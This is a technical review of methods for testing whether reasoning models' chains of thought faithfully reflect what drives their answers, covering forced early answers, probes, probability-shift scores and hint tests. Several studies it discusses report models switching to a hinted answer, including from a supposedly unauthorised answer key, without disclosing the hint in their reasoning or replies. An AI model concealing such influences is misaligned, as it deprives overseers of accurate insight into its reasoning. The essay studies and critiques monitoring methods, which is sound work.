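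Model size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Boppana and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, and their probe's accuracy averaged 64% over all positions in the trace. The narrow window is a more likely cause. The length limit excluded questions that needed long traces, which should have made early answers easier to find.

Han and colleagues do not use this result in their main argument because one of its controls failed. Their main concern is that a probe may detect the option the model is about to mention instead of the one it will choose. Just before the model first mentioned an option other than its final answer, the probe identified the upcoming option with 0.794 accuracy and the final answer with 0.303. The failed control was a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 0.426 when guessing should give 0.333, partly because models tend to discuss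 options in order.

Forced answers may have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Theater*, the accuracy of forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models fell in the second half of the trace, when one would expect the model to be closer to its conclusion. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may depend too much on whatever the model is working out at that moment. The brief flips in Datta and colleagues' results could have the same cause. Experimenters could check by comparing the new answer at each flip with the option named in the sentence before the flip.

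Han and colleagues then ran a follow-up with Qwen3-8B and a probe that could use the whole trace. The result supports the view that the final answer can be read early in the trace. On 467 MMLU questions, the probe identified the final answer much better than the option about to appear. Even before the trace mentioned any option letter, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not simply solving the questions itself.

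The two experiments used different models, probes, and positions in the trace, so they don't establish which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues also argue that even a strong early reading of the final answer does not show when the model committed to it.

### Already decided, or made to guess

Suppose a model answers C when forced to answer after the first paragraph of its trace, and its final answer is also C. It may have settled on C by the end of that paragraph and written the rest of the trace without using it to choose. Or it may have had a slight preference for C, guessed it because it had to name a letter, and later worked out that C was right. The answers are the same in both cases, so they don't show which one occurred.

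Some of the evidence suggests that R1 settles on an answer early. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave one option a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. These traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the beginning, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

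Datta and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's internal states to predict whether the forced answer had reached its final value. Stopping traces with this probe saved 483 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens (513) but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The model's internal state therefore contains some information about whether more reasoning will change its answer.

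Still, being able to predict a model's answer doesn't show that the model has already chosen it. A waiter may correctly predict a regular customer's order before the customer has decided. Probes on R1 could predict its final answer better than chance while it was still processing the prompt, and it would be odd to call that early predictability a decision.

The comparison with the monitor also exaggerates how early the model decides, because the monitor could reply "N/A" but the forced answer had to be a letter. Suppose a model has a 60% preference for the option it will eventually choose, and its trace so far favours no option. The forced answer will count as correct and the monitor's "N/A" will not, although the model may be far from certain.

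Multiple choice also lets some guesses match by luck. If a share d of the answers are already decided and the model guesses evenly among four options on the rest, the forced answer will match the final one at a rate of

d + (1 − d)/4

A match rate of 40% would then mean that only 20% of the answers were decided. Real guesses are usually better than random, which would make the decided share even smaller. Guesses are correct much less often when there are no options to choose from. Garcia found that the model could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time on arithmetic problems it eventually solved. Similarly, only 19% of Qwen3-4B's answers to Datta and colleagues' numeric problems stayed the same throughout, though these problems may also need more reasoning than their multiple-choice questions.

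A forced answer can stay the same for a whole trace and still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and it got only 5.2% right. Its forced answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer throughout on at least 34% of all the questions. The model may have committed to these answers, or its reasoning may have produced nothing better than its first guess.

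Good evidence shows that, for large models on easy recall questions, an early preference usually predicts the final answer, but the evidence that the remaining reasoning could not have changed that answer is much weaker. It is safer to describe an early forced answer as the model's output when stopped than as proof that its final answer was already fixed.

### Tests that could separate the two

The experimenter could add a fifth choice, "not decided yet", and measure how often the model picks it at each cut. Some models might tend to pick or avoid this choice regardless of their reasoning, so the experimenter would also need to test it at the end of complete traces, where models should rarely pick it.

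Experimenters could also force the answer at the same point in the trace using several prefixes and different option orders. A model that has settled on an answer should choose the same option each time, even when its letter changes. If the option order is fixed and the model chooses B after a JSON prefix but D after "Answer:", the forced answer depends on the prefix, and neither letter is good evidence that the model had decided.

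A more expensive test is to resume the original trace from the cut many times, with ordinary sampling, and record where each continuation ends. The experimenter can then compare these endings with the forced answer:

| Forced answer at the cut | Where the continuations end | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| C | nearly always C | consistent with an early decision |
| C | spread over several options | a guess, which may match by luck |
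| B | nearly always C | the remaining reasoning usually produces the answer |
| B | spread over several options | undecided |

The forced answer is needed as well because every continuation may end with the right answer even if the model could not have given it at the start, as can happen with a multiplication problem. Even the first row is not proof, since a good guess and later reasoning can independently lead to the same option. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling can require a prohibitive amount of compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or very long traces. Testing a few cuts on a sample of questions could reduce the compute needed.

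The closest test found comes from forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forced answer given without a chain of thought with the model's most common answer when it reasons freely. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, and on 56% in a subset from the first quarter of 2026. On about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning made the leading candidate more probable. The study concludes that reasoning mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made. But the forced answers revealed other candidates, so the model often started with a favourite and some doubt. The study forced answers only before any reasoning, not at several points along the trace.

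Changing the model's internal state would be a more direct test. Han and colleagues tried pushing Qwen3.5-4B's state towards a different answer on an artificial reasoning task. The push changed none of 400 answers even at the position where the model writes its answer, where it should have worked, so they drew no conclusion. In a second, exploratory experiment, they replaced the state just before the model mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another. This changed the next candidate mentioned in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

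## Counting changed answers or measuring shifts in probability

The tests described so far mostly count changed answers. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can also measure how far the original answer's probability moves, which detects effects too small to change the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* argues for this with two examples. When only changed answers are counted, an edit that moves an option from 49% to 51% is treated as important, while one that moves an option from 1% to 49% can leave the top answer the same and count for nothing, although the shift is 24 times as large. The paper edited questions instead of chains of thought, but the argument applies to both.

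### Three scores from the same probabilities

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, calculated both kinds of score from the same model outputs. They wanted to know whether models depend more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. They expected this on knowledge questions, where a model that can't recall a fact has to reason to an answer, but not on questions that require reasoning in any language.

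They gave four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse) the same 1,347 MMLU questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Four of the eight subjects mainly test knowledge and four mainly test reasoning. They then altered each chain of thought in four ways:

- keeping only the first third
- replacing every character with a dot
- having another model swap one word for its antonym
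- having another model paraphrase the first three-quarters, after which the original model wrote the rest.

After each alteration, they put the model's original answer back at the end and recorded the probability the model gave it. Let z be the probability of answer a after the original chain, and z′ its probability after the altered one:

drop in probability: Δp = z − z′

drop in log-probability: Δlog p = log z − log z′

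changed answer: Φ = 1 if another option is now the most probable, otherwise 0

Two invented cases show how the scores can conflict:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| Δp | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Δlog p | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Φ | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the original answer keeps more than half the probability, so it remains the most probable answer. Both continuous scores are higher in this case than in the second, but a count of changed answers includes only the second.

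Resck and colleagues counted a change only if another token led by more than 0.05 in probability. In the second case, the competing token leads by 0.08, so the change counts, but it would not have counted if that token's probability had been 0.34. The formula in their main text compares only the answer options, but their appendix allows any token to take the lead, so a model about to write a full stop instead of a letter would count as having changed its answer.

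The two continuous scores can also conflict. Δp can't exceed the starting probability z, so an answer that starts at 0.40 can lose at most 0.40. Δlog p has no such limit, so a few extreme drops can dominate its average. Suppose 5 answers in 100 fall from 0.99 to one in a billion and the other 95 don't move. The average Δlog p is 1.04, the same as if all 100 had fallen from 0.99 to 0.35. The average Δp is 0.05 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

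### How well the scores agree

Resck and colleagues compared the scores across individual outputs. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was at least 0.67 for every pair of scores and every alteration. The table also gives rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two scores place the outputs:

| Alteration | Δp and Δlog p, Pearson | Δp and Δlog p, rank | Δp and Φ, Pearson | Δp and Φ, rank |
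|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third kept | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Dots | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| One-word mistake | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The two continuous scores rank the outputs almost identically. The rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.64 with changed answers look like serious disagreement, but they are about as high as they could be. A yes-or-no score leaves most outputs tied, which limits its rank correlation with a continuous score. If a share f of answers changes, the limit is

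√(3f(1 − f))

when the continuous score has few ties of its own. One-word mistakes changed 8% of answers and paraphrases changed 16%, which gives limits of 0.47 and 0.63. The changed answers must therefore have been almost exactly those with the largest drops, and conflicts like the two invented cases must have been rare.

Conflicts were rare because these models nearly always put almost all their probability on one answer. The median z was 1.00 to two decimal places, and when an answer changed, the probability of the original answer usually fell from near 1 to near 0. A model that spreads its probability more evenly would produce more conflicts.

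A change count still doesn't measure differences among the answers that stayed the same. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses only questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so the rate of changed answers would be zero. It switches off internal features active in both conditions and measures how far the answer's probability drops.

### When the choice of score changes the finding

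For each score and alteration, Resck and colleagues estimated how dependence on the chain changes with the amount of text available in a language. They did this separately for knowledge and reasoning subjects, then subtracted the reasoning slope from the knowledge slope. Their hypothesis predicts a negative difference:

| Alteration | Δp | Δlog p | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third kept | −0.009 | −0.31 | −0.002 |
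| Dots | −0.034 | −0.23 | −0.026 |
| One-word mistake | −0.016 | −0.17 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | −0.002 | −0.19 | +0.003 |

The difference has the predicted sign in eleven of the twelve combinations and is statistically significant in seven. Three of the seven come from Δlog p and two from each of the other scores. Counting only changed answers would have shown the same pattern with weaker support. All twelve results start from the same questions and original chains, so they are not independent confirmations.

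The scores differ more for individual models. Here the gap is the rank correlation between dependence on the chain and the amount of text on knowledge subjects, minus the same correlation on reasoning subjects:

| Model | Gap, Δp | Gap, Δlog p | Gap, Φ | Valid outputs in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.52 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.37 | −0.24 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.36 | −0.21 | −0.36 | 53% |
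| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 69% |

Counting changed answers eliminates Qwen's gap, which was already small. Gemma's gap is the same for Δp and changed answers but noticeably smaller for Δlog p. The choice between two continuous scores can therefore matter as much as the choice between a continuous score and a count of changed answers.

### The missing Yoruba answers

The last column of that table is a reason for caution because, with either continuous score, the fewer valid outputs a model produced in Yoruba, the larger its gap. A valid output contained both a chain of thought and an answer in the requested box. Across the four models, the valid share fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba. The appendix attributes this mostly to Aya, which rarely produced valid outputs in Swahili or Yoruba, and to Llama in Yoruba.

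Resck and colleagues averaged the scores within each combination of model, subject and language, then weighted the combinations equally so that the mix of models wouldn't change between languages. But Aya's 4% is only about 54 Yoruba answers, or seven per subject, so an average of seven Aya answers counts as much as an average of about 116 Qwen answers.

The result for one-word mistakes weakens when the sparse groups are removed. The difference in Δlog p between knowledge and reasoning subjects shrinks from −0.17 to −0.06 without Aya and Llama, and to −0.04 when only combinations with at least 30 outputs are included. Neither of these smaller differences is statistically significant. A comparison of questions with valid answers in both English and Yoruba supports the result more strongly. On knowledge subjects, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times,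 compared with 73 and 40 on reasoning subjects. Using the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but a model's valid Yoruba outputs may still be unusual.

The results for dots are more robust, with a significant difference in 19 of 21 checks. Here the count of changed answers was more stable than the change in log-probability. Requiring at least 30 outputs shrank the difference in Δlog p from −0.23 to −0.01, but the difference in changed answers only from −0.026 to −0.021. This is probably because a few very large drops can dominate a small group's average Δlog p, whereas each changed answer counts only once.

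Resck and colleagues acknowledge that the invalid outputs might have behaved differently. The limits for parse failures apply here too. If 10% of the valid Yoruba answers changed, the rate for all questions could be anywhere from 3.5% to 68.5%.

### How sure the model was at the start

In the study, a one-word mistake moved 4% of answers on knowledge subjects in English and 35% in Yoruba. An answer counted as moved if Δlog p exceeded 0.01, a relative fall in probability of about 1%, which turns a continuous score back into a yes-or-no score with a very low threshold. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the same mistakes changed only 2% of answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba.

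A low threshold is easier to cross when the model is less certain. Suppose an altered chain always divides the odds in favour of the original answer by 2.7, and one rival has all the remaining probability:

| Probability before | Probability after | Δp | Δlog p | Moved by the 1% rule? | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.002 | no | no |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.16 | yes | no |
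| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.52 | yes | yes |

The alteration changes the odds by the same factor in every row, but every score depends on the answer's initial probability. In the real data, 93% of valid English answers had a probability above 0.99, compared with 63% of valid Yoruba answers. Some of the rise from 4% to 35% could therefore come from lower certainty rather than a stronger effect of the chain's text.

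Two of the study's checks count against this explanation. If low certainty alone caused larger drops, less certain answers should also drop further within a single language, but the correlation between certainty and drop size there was about zero. The difference between knowledge and reasoning also remained almost unchanged at −0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence in its answer. But both checks used the size of Δlog p, so they don't show how much of the rise from 4% to 35% depends on the 1% threshold.

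### What normalising over the options hides

Resck and colleagues used the answer's probability among all possible continuations. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to one. They added each chain to the prompt one step at a time, asked for the answer after each step, and plotted the rescaled probability of the model's final answer. They call the result a confidence trajectory.

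One study tested eight models on commonsense, logic, law-school admission and graduate-level science questions. The final answer differed from the initial one in 65% of cases for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The confidence of instruction-tuned models stayed mostly flat during reasoning, except on harder questions such as those in GPQA. QwQ-32B's confidence sometimes shifted considerably while its answer stayed the same, and counting changed answers would have missed those shifts.

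The distilled models' confidence often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was needed, but a last step that just states the answer would produce the same jump.

Rescaling also removes information. Let M be the total probability of all the options. The rescaled probability of answer a is P(a) / M, so

drop in log P(a) = drop in log(P(a) / M) + drop in log M

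The first term on the right measures a shift between the options, and the second a shift between the options and everything else the model might write. A confidence trajectory shows only the first. In this invented example, it stays flat while the raw probabilities change enormously:

| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, before reasoning | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.998 |
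| Raw, after reasoning | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Rescaled, both times | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

The trajectory for A stays at 0.60 and shows no effect of the reasoning, although A has become 490 times as probable. The reasoning may have prepared the model to answer, or the model may only have reached the point where it writes a letter. The raw probability has the opposite weakness. It falls when the model switches from writing a letter to writing "The", even if the model is no less confident in the answer. Reporting the two terms separately would show which kind of shift occurred.

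When M is tiny, the ranking of the letters may also be a poor guide to what the model knows. This may have affected the distilled models. Without reasoning, the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 19% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options gives 20%. Under the same condition, it scored 86% on the reading-comprehension part of the law-school test, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 87% on CommonsenseQA. It seems more likely that the letter readout failed on CommonsenseQA than that the distilled model lacked common sense.

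Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't report M, so this is a conjecture. With reasoning, the distilled model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose to 86%, so at least 67% of its answers changed. If the initial readout did fail, part of the 65% average measures that failure rather than reliance on reasoning.

### Do probability scores detect unfaithful reasoning better?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, compared the two kinds of score using explanations whose faithfulness they controlled. They edited a model's stored facts so that one version identifies Rihanna as a researcher and another identifies her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. They counted how often a test gave the faithful explanation the higher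 score.

With Qwen2.5-7B on fact-checking questions, early answering succeeded in 3.0% of pairs when scored by changed answers and 75.2% when scored by the drop in probability. Continuous scores, such as the drop in probability, did better for all four chain-of-thought tests on all four tasks, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that they are more diagnostic.

This comparison puts change counts at a disadvantage because the formula counts a tie as a failure. Two explanations tie when both change the answer or neither does. A yes-or-no score assigned by coin flips would succeed in only 25% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random continuous score. The 3.0% could therefore mostly reflect ties rather than wrong choices, but the paper doesn't report the number of ties.

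The continuous scores were also often no better than chance. Early answering succeeded in 47 to 50% of pairs with Qwen on the other three tasks, and in 29 to 47% of pairs with Gemma 2 9B on all four tasks.

Shen and colleagues tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning against their expert labels. Answer Tracing, their closest equivalent to a confidence trajectory, tracks the probability of the final answer along the chain, which should rise if the reasoning is faithful. Information Gain measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the words of the chain, so it doesn't involve the answer. Both need token probabilities, so they could be run only on the two open models. The averages below, calculated from the published results, cover those two models on four question sets. F1 combines the share of unfaithful chains that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

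| Detector | Based on | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 39.8 |
| Adding mistakes | changed answers | 52.1 |
| Early answering | changed answers | 45.4 |
| Paraphrasing | changed answers | 39.1 |
| Shuffling options | changed answers | 38.0 |
| Removing steps | changed answers | 37.1 |
| Answer Tracing | probability of the answer | 46.7 |
| Information Gain | probability of the chain | 37.7 |
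| Model judge, step by step | reading the chain | 64.0 |
| Model judge, whole chain | reading the chain | 72.2 |

These averages don't support Shen and colleagues' claim that the probability-based methods perform worst. Information Gain scored slightly higher than removing steps, and Answer Tracing scored higher than four of the five change-based tests. But much of Answer Tracing's average comes from an F1 of 76.2 for Llama 3.1 on biomedical questions. A high F1 can mean very little, since a detector that labeled every chain unfaithful would score 75 if 60% of the chains were unfaithful. Answer Tracing's agreement with the experts beyond chance was only 5 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 on those questions and below zero in the other seven cases.

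The model judges did much better, but they had an advantage because they were given the same text as the experts, and the judging prompt printed with the benchmark describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the experts' instructions. The judges also did not always do better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the biomedical questions, removing steps scored 66.7, while the better of the two judges scored 42.5.

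A continuous score can also rank models in an unexpected order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* measured how far the distribution over answers shifts when the model can no longer read its chain. It used questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and counted a chain as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%, but losing access to the chain shifted Qwen's answers less. The paper treats this as a fault in the score, but the two results are compatible because a model can acknowledge a hint in a chain that its answer doesn't depend on.

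## Hint tests and the comparison of published rates

Hint tests check whether a chain of thought discloses something in the prompt that changed the model's answer:

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. They keep only the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option.
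4. They count how many of the chains written with the hint acknowledge it.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose chain acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Papers usually call this rate "faithfulness". *Inference-Time-Compute*, a 2025 research note, ran the test on MMLU questions with two early reasoning models. QwQ-32B-Preview acknowledged the professor's hint in 52% of the cases where it switched its answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so in 47%. The highest rate among six non-reasoning models was 13%.

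In the comments under the note, a reader asked why it hadn't used the 2023 Anthropic tests. One author replied that a group had spent about two months trying to. Cutting a chain of thought short shows nothing on a question as easy as "10 + 10", but a hint test can still catch an undisclosed influence on the answer. The author also objected that a model forced to answer straight after an inserted mistake has no chance to point it out. That objection doesn't apply to the original procedure, because the model continued its reasoning after the mistake.

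The disadvantage of a hint test is that it covers only the questions on which the answer switches.

### Misread answers in the denominator

Step 3 requires two answers per question, so answer extraction determines which chains count toward the rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and misread answers create 20 false switches. The chains for those 20 questions don't mention the hint, because it had no effect.

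| Hint | Real switches | Chains that acknowledge it | True rate | Rate with 20 false switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 180 | 60% | 180 / 320 = 56% |
| Weak | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 / 70 = 43% |

Errors on 2% of the questions lower the weak hint's rate by 17 points and the strong hint's by 4. A researcher comparing the two rates would wrongly conclude that the model is less likely to disclose that it used the weak hint.

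Misreading can also raise the rate. A model may write that the professor chose D, reject that, and answer B. A parser that takes its letter from the reasoning could return D, creating a false switch whose chain mentions the hint. If all 20 false switches were of this kind and the judge accepted any mention, the weak hint's rate would rise to 50 / 70, or 71%.

Chance switches have the same effect as misread ones. *Inference-Time-Compute* reports that answers switched 1 to 5% of the time through randomness or sensitivity to the prompt, compared with 10 to 30% under the hints it studied. If every chance switch had landed on the hinted option, chance would account for between a thirtieth and half of the switches. In the worst case, a model that acknowledged every hint that influenced it would score 50%.

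With weak hints in other studies, models switch answers at about this background rate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* includes a hint that marks the correct option with black squares in four solved examples, then marks the hinted option in the test question. With this hint, three small models switched between 2.9 and 4.0% of their answers on ARC Easy, and the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in any of those chains. The hint may not have caused some of these switches, and a control run with an irrelevant addition to the prompt would show how many.

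### Twelve open models and six hints

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran hint tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The tests used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond.

Five hints added text to the prompt: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, an answer key in metadata tags, a note about what an automated grader expects, and an answer key supposedly obtained without authorisation. A sixth hint moved the hinted option to position A. It produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs (3.1%), and Young excluded it from the acknowledgement rates because it added no text for the chain of thought to mention.

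The five text hints produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

Young told the models to end with a single letter and ran them at temperature zero. The paper doesn't give the rule for extracting that letter, although the code is public. Young's extraction found no answer in between 0 and 58 of each model's 498 baseline replies. Young dropped these replies from the accuracy figures but doesn't say how they were handled when counting switches. Under the published rule, an empty baseline answer differs from every letter, so the question would count as a switch whenever the model chose the hinted option in the second run.

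Each question also has only one baseline reply for all its hints, and those hints all point to the same wrong option. If a model chose that option in its baseline reply and the readout missed it, the question could count as a false switch under all five text hints.

Some hinted runs must be missing too. The paper gives OLMo-3-7B-Think an average switch rate of 26.3% across the six hints, which would be about 786 switches at 498 runs per hint. The model switched 580 times under the text hints, and even if it made all 186 switches recorded under the reordering hint, the total would be only 766. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains of the twelve models, so replies that hit the token or time limit are one possible cause.

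The number of switches also affects the ranking of models, because the overall rate weights each hint by the number of switches it produced. GPT-OSS-120B ranks second overall with 84.9%. If all five hints are weighted equally, its rate falls to 65.1% and it ranks fifth, while Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to third. A readout that misses more switches under one hint than under another would change these weights.

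### The same switches under different judges

Once the readout has selected the switched answers, someone has to decide which chains acknowledge the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 chains to three classifiers:

- Search patterns alone, which look for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%.
- The same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on every chain without a match, found one in 82.6%.
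- Claude Sonnet 4, judging every chain, found one in 69.7%.

The first figure is doubtful. Young's breakdown by model does add up to about 74.4%, but the breakdown by hint adds up to 81.9%.

The classifiers differ mainly in what they accept. A chain might report that the professor suggested B and then claim that careful analysis also leads to B. The search patterns accept the mention. Sonnet had instructions to accept a hint only if the chain treats it as a reason for the answer, so it rejects this one. The effect varies greatly by hint:

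| Hint | Switches | Share of runs that switched | Patterns and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 650 | 10.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34.0% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 25.6% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grader | 2,829 | 47.3% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 54.1% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, 883 chains passed only with the patterns and panel, and 2 passed only with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the patterns and panel (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These moves contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that rankings stay stable across the two classifiers. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.67.

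All three classifiers received the same switches, so none of this variation comes from the answer readout, and a better parser would not reduce it. But readout errors can make a strict judge wrong. Sonnet is right to reject a chain that describes an independent analysis if the hint caused the switch, because the description is false, but it may be true if the switch came from a misreading or chance.

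The language-model judges also received shortened chains. The panel received 4,000 characters, and Sonnet received 8,000, with the middle of the chain removed. OLMo-3-7B-Think's median chain had 3,818 tokens, or about 15,000 characters at a typical four characters per token. An acknowledgement of the hint in the missing text would not count.

The measured rate also depends on whether the judge looks for the hint in the private reasoning or in the reply. With a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing in their replies what they had recognised in their reasoning. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the system prompt asked for the final answer as a single letter, so a model that complied exactly could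 not mention a hint in its reply.

These choices can greatly change a single model's rate. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%, while Young's data give 74.8% with Sonnet and 94.8% with the patterns and panel. Young also worded the hints more explicitly and may have tested a newer version of R1, so the judges don't account for the whole difference from 39%.

### Chains that omit the hint but affect the answer

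Even a perfect judge would establish only whether the chain mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain can omit a hint and still be faithful. They see many such chains as incomplete, since any short text must omit some of what influenced the answer.

They took the chains that omitted the hint and gave them two other tests. One replaced the chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The other trained the model to "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time, then asked the question again without a chain. It counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. These are the results for the professor's hint on ARC Easy:

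| Model | Switched answers | Chain omits the hint | Dots change the answer | Unlearning changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,427 | 1,181 (83%) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 161 | 158 (98%) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 345 | 318 (92%) | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

The denominators shrink partly because the unlearning test needs questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. The bigger problem is that Llama 3 8B often wrote an empty or meaningless chain when given a hint. The dots test excluded these chains, but the hint test had already counted them as omitting the hint. Of the model's 345 switched answers, 27 (8%) had a chain that acknowledged the hint. Without the 240 chains that the dots test excluded, the rate would be 27 of 105 (26%).

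The unlearning results need a correction for collateral damage. Unlearning a step from one question also changed some of the model's answers to unrelated questions, 7.5% of them for Gemma in this setting. If a chain has five steps and each carries an independent 7.5% risk, the chance of at least one accidental change is

1 − 0.925⁵ = 32%

Gemma's rate of 34% could therefore be almost entirely accidental. The same calculation gives 11% for Llama 3.2 3B, far below its rate of 65%, so Llama's result is much better evidence that the steps mattered.

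Zaman and Srivastava also took the chain written with the hint present and placed it after the original question, without the hint. When the hint was the professor's, this raised the probability of the hinted option for all three small models on every task, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. They conclude that the chain carries part of the hint's influence. But the sample chains in the paper end by stating an answer, so some of this effect, and some of the effect of the dots, could come from copying the stated letter.

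Their last argument is that sampling more chains often produces one that acknowledges the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgement approached 90% with 16 chains. They take this as evidence that the model had too little room to mention everything. However, a model that acknowledges the hint in 13% of chains, independently each time, would also reach 89% with 16 chains. For the metadata and black-square hints, the chance barely rose with more chains for most models, as expected if the rate per chain is near zero.

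The main claim holds despite these objections, at least for Llama 3.2 3B. Some chains that omit a hint do affect the answer. This doesn't contradict the hint test, which measures whether the chain discloses the hint, not whether the answer depends on the chain. Someone monitoring a model for hidden influences still needs to know about the omission.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, against human labels on 100 switched answers. It matched the human labels on 80, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that the judge found 14 acknowledgements and the humans 16, with only 5 in common. The two overall rates were close even though the humans disagreed with most of the acknowledgements the judge found. The dots and unlearning tests gave similar results when repeated on chains with no keyword from the hint, so the judge's errors don't seem to drive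 the main finding.

### "Early answering" without a partial chain

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, credits early answering to the 2023 Anthropic study but gives the model none of its earlier chain of thought. Instead, Mehta sends a new prompt with the question and the instruction "Answer with ONLY the final numeric answer, no explanation". Mehta counts the reasoning as faithful if the number differs from the one the model gave after reasoning.

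Mehta's test legitimately compares no reasoning with full reasoning, but it can't show when in the chain an answer settles. It also differs from the earliest cut in the 2023 study, which kept the same closing request in every condition. Mehta used different instructions in the two prompts, and sampled the reasoning at temperature 0.7 and the direct answer at zero.

Mehta tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems. The parser looks for a boxed number, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, and finally takes the last number in the reply. With one chain per problem, the answer changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

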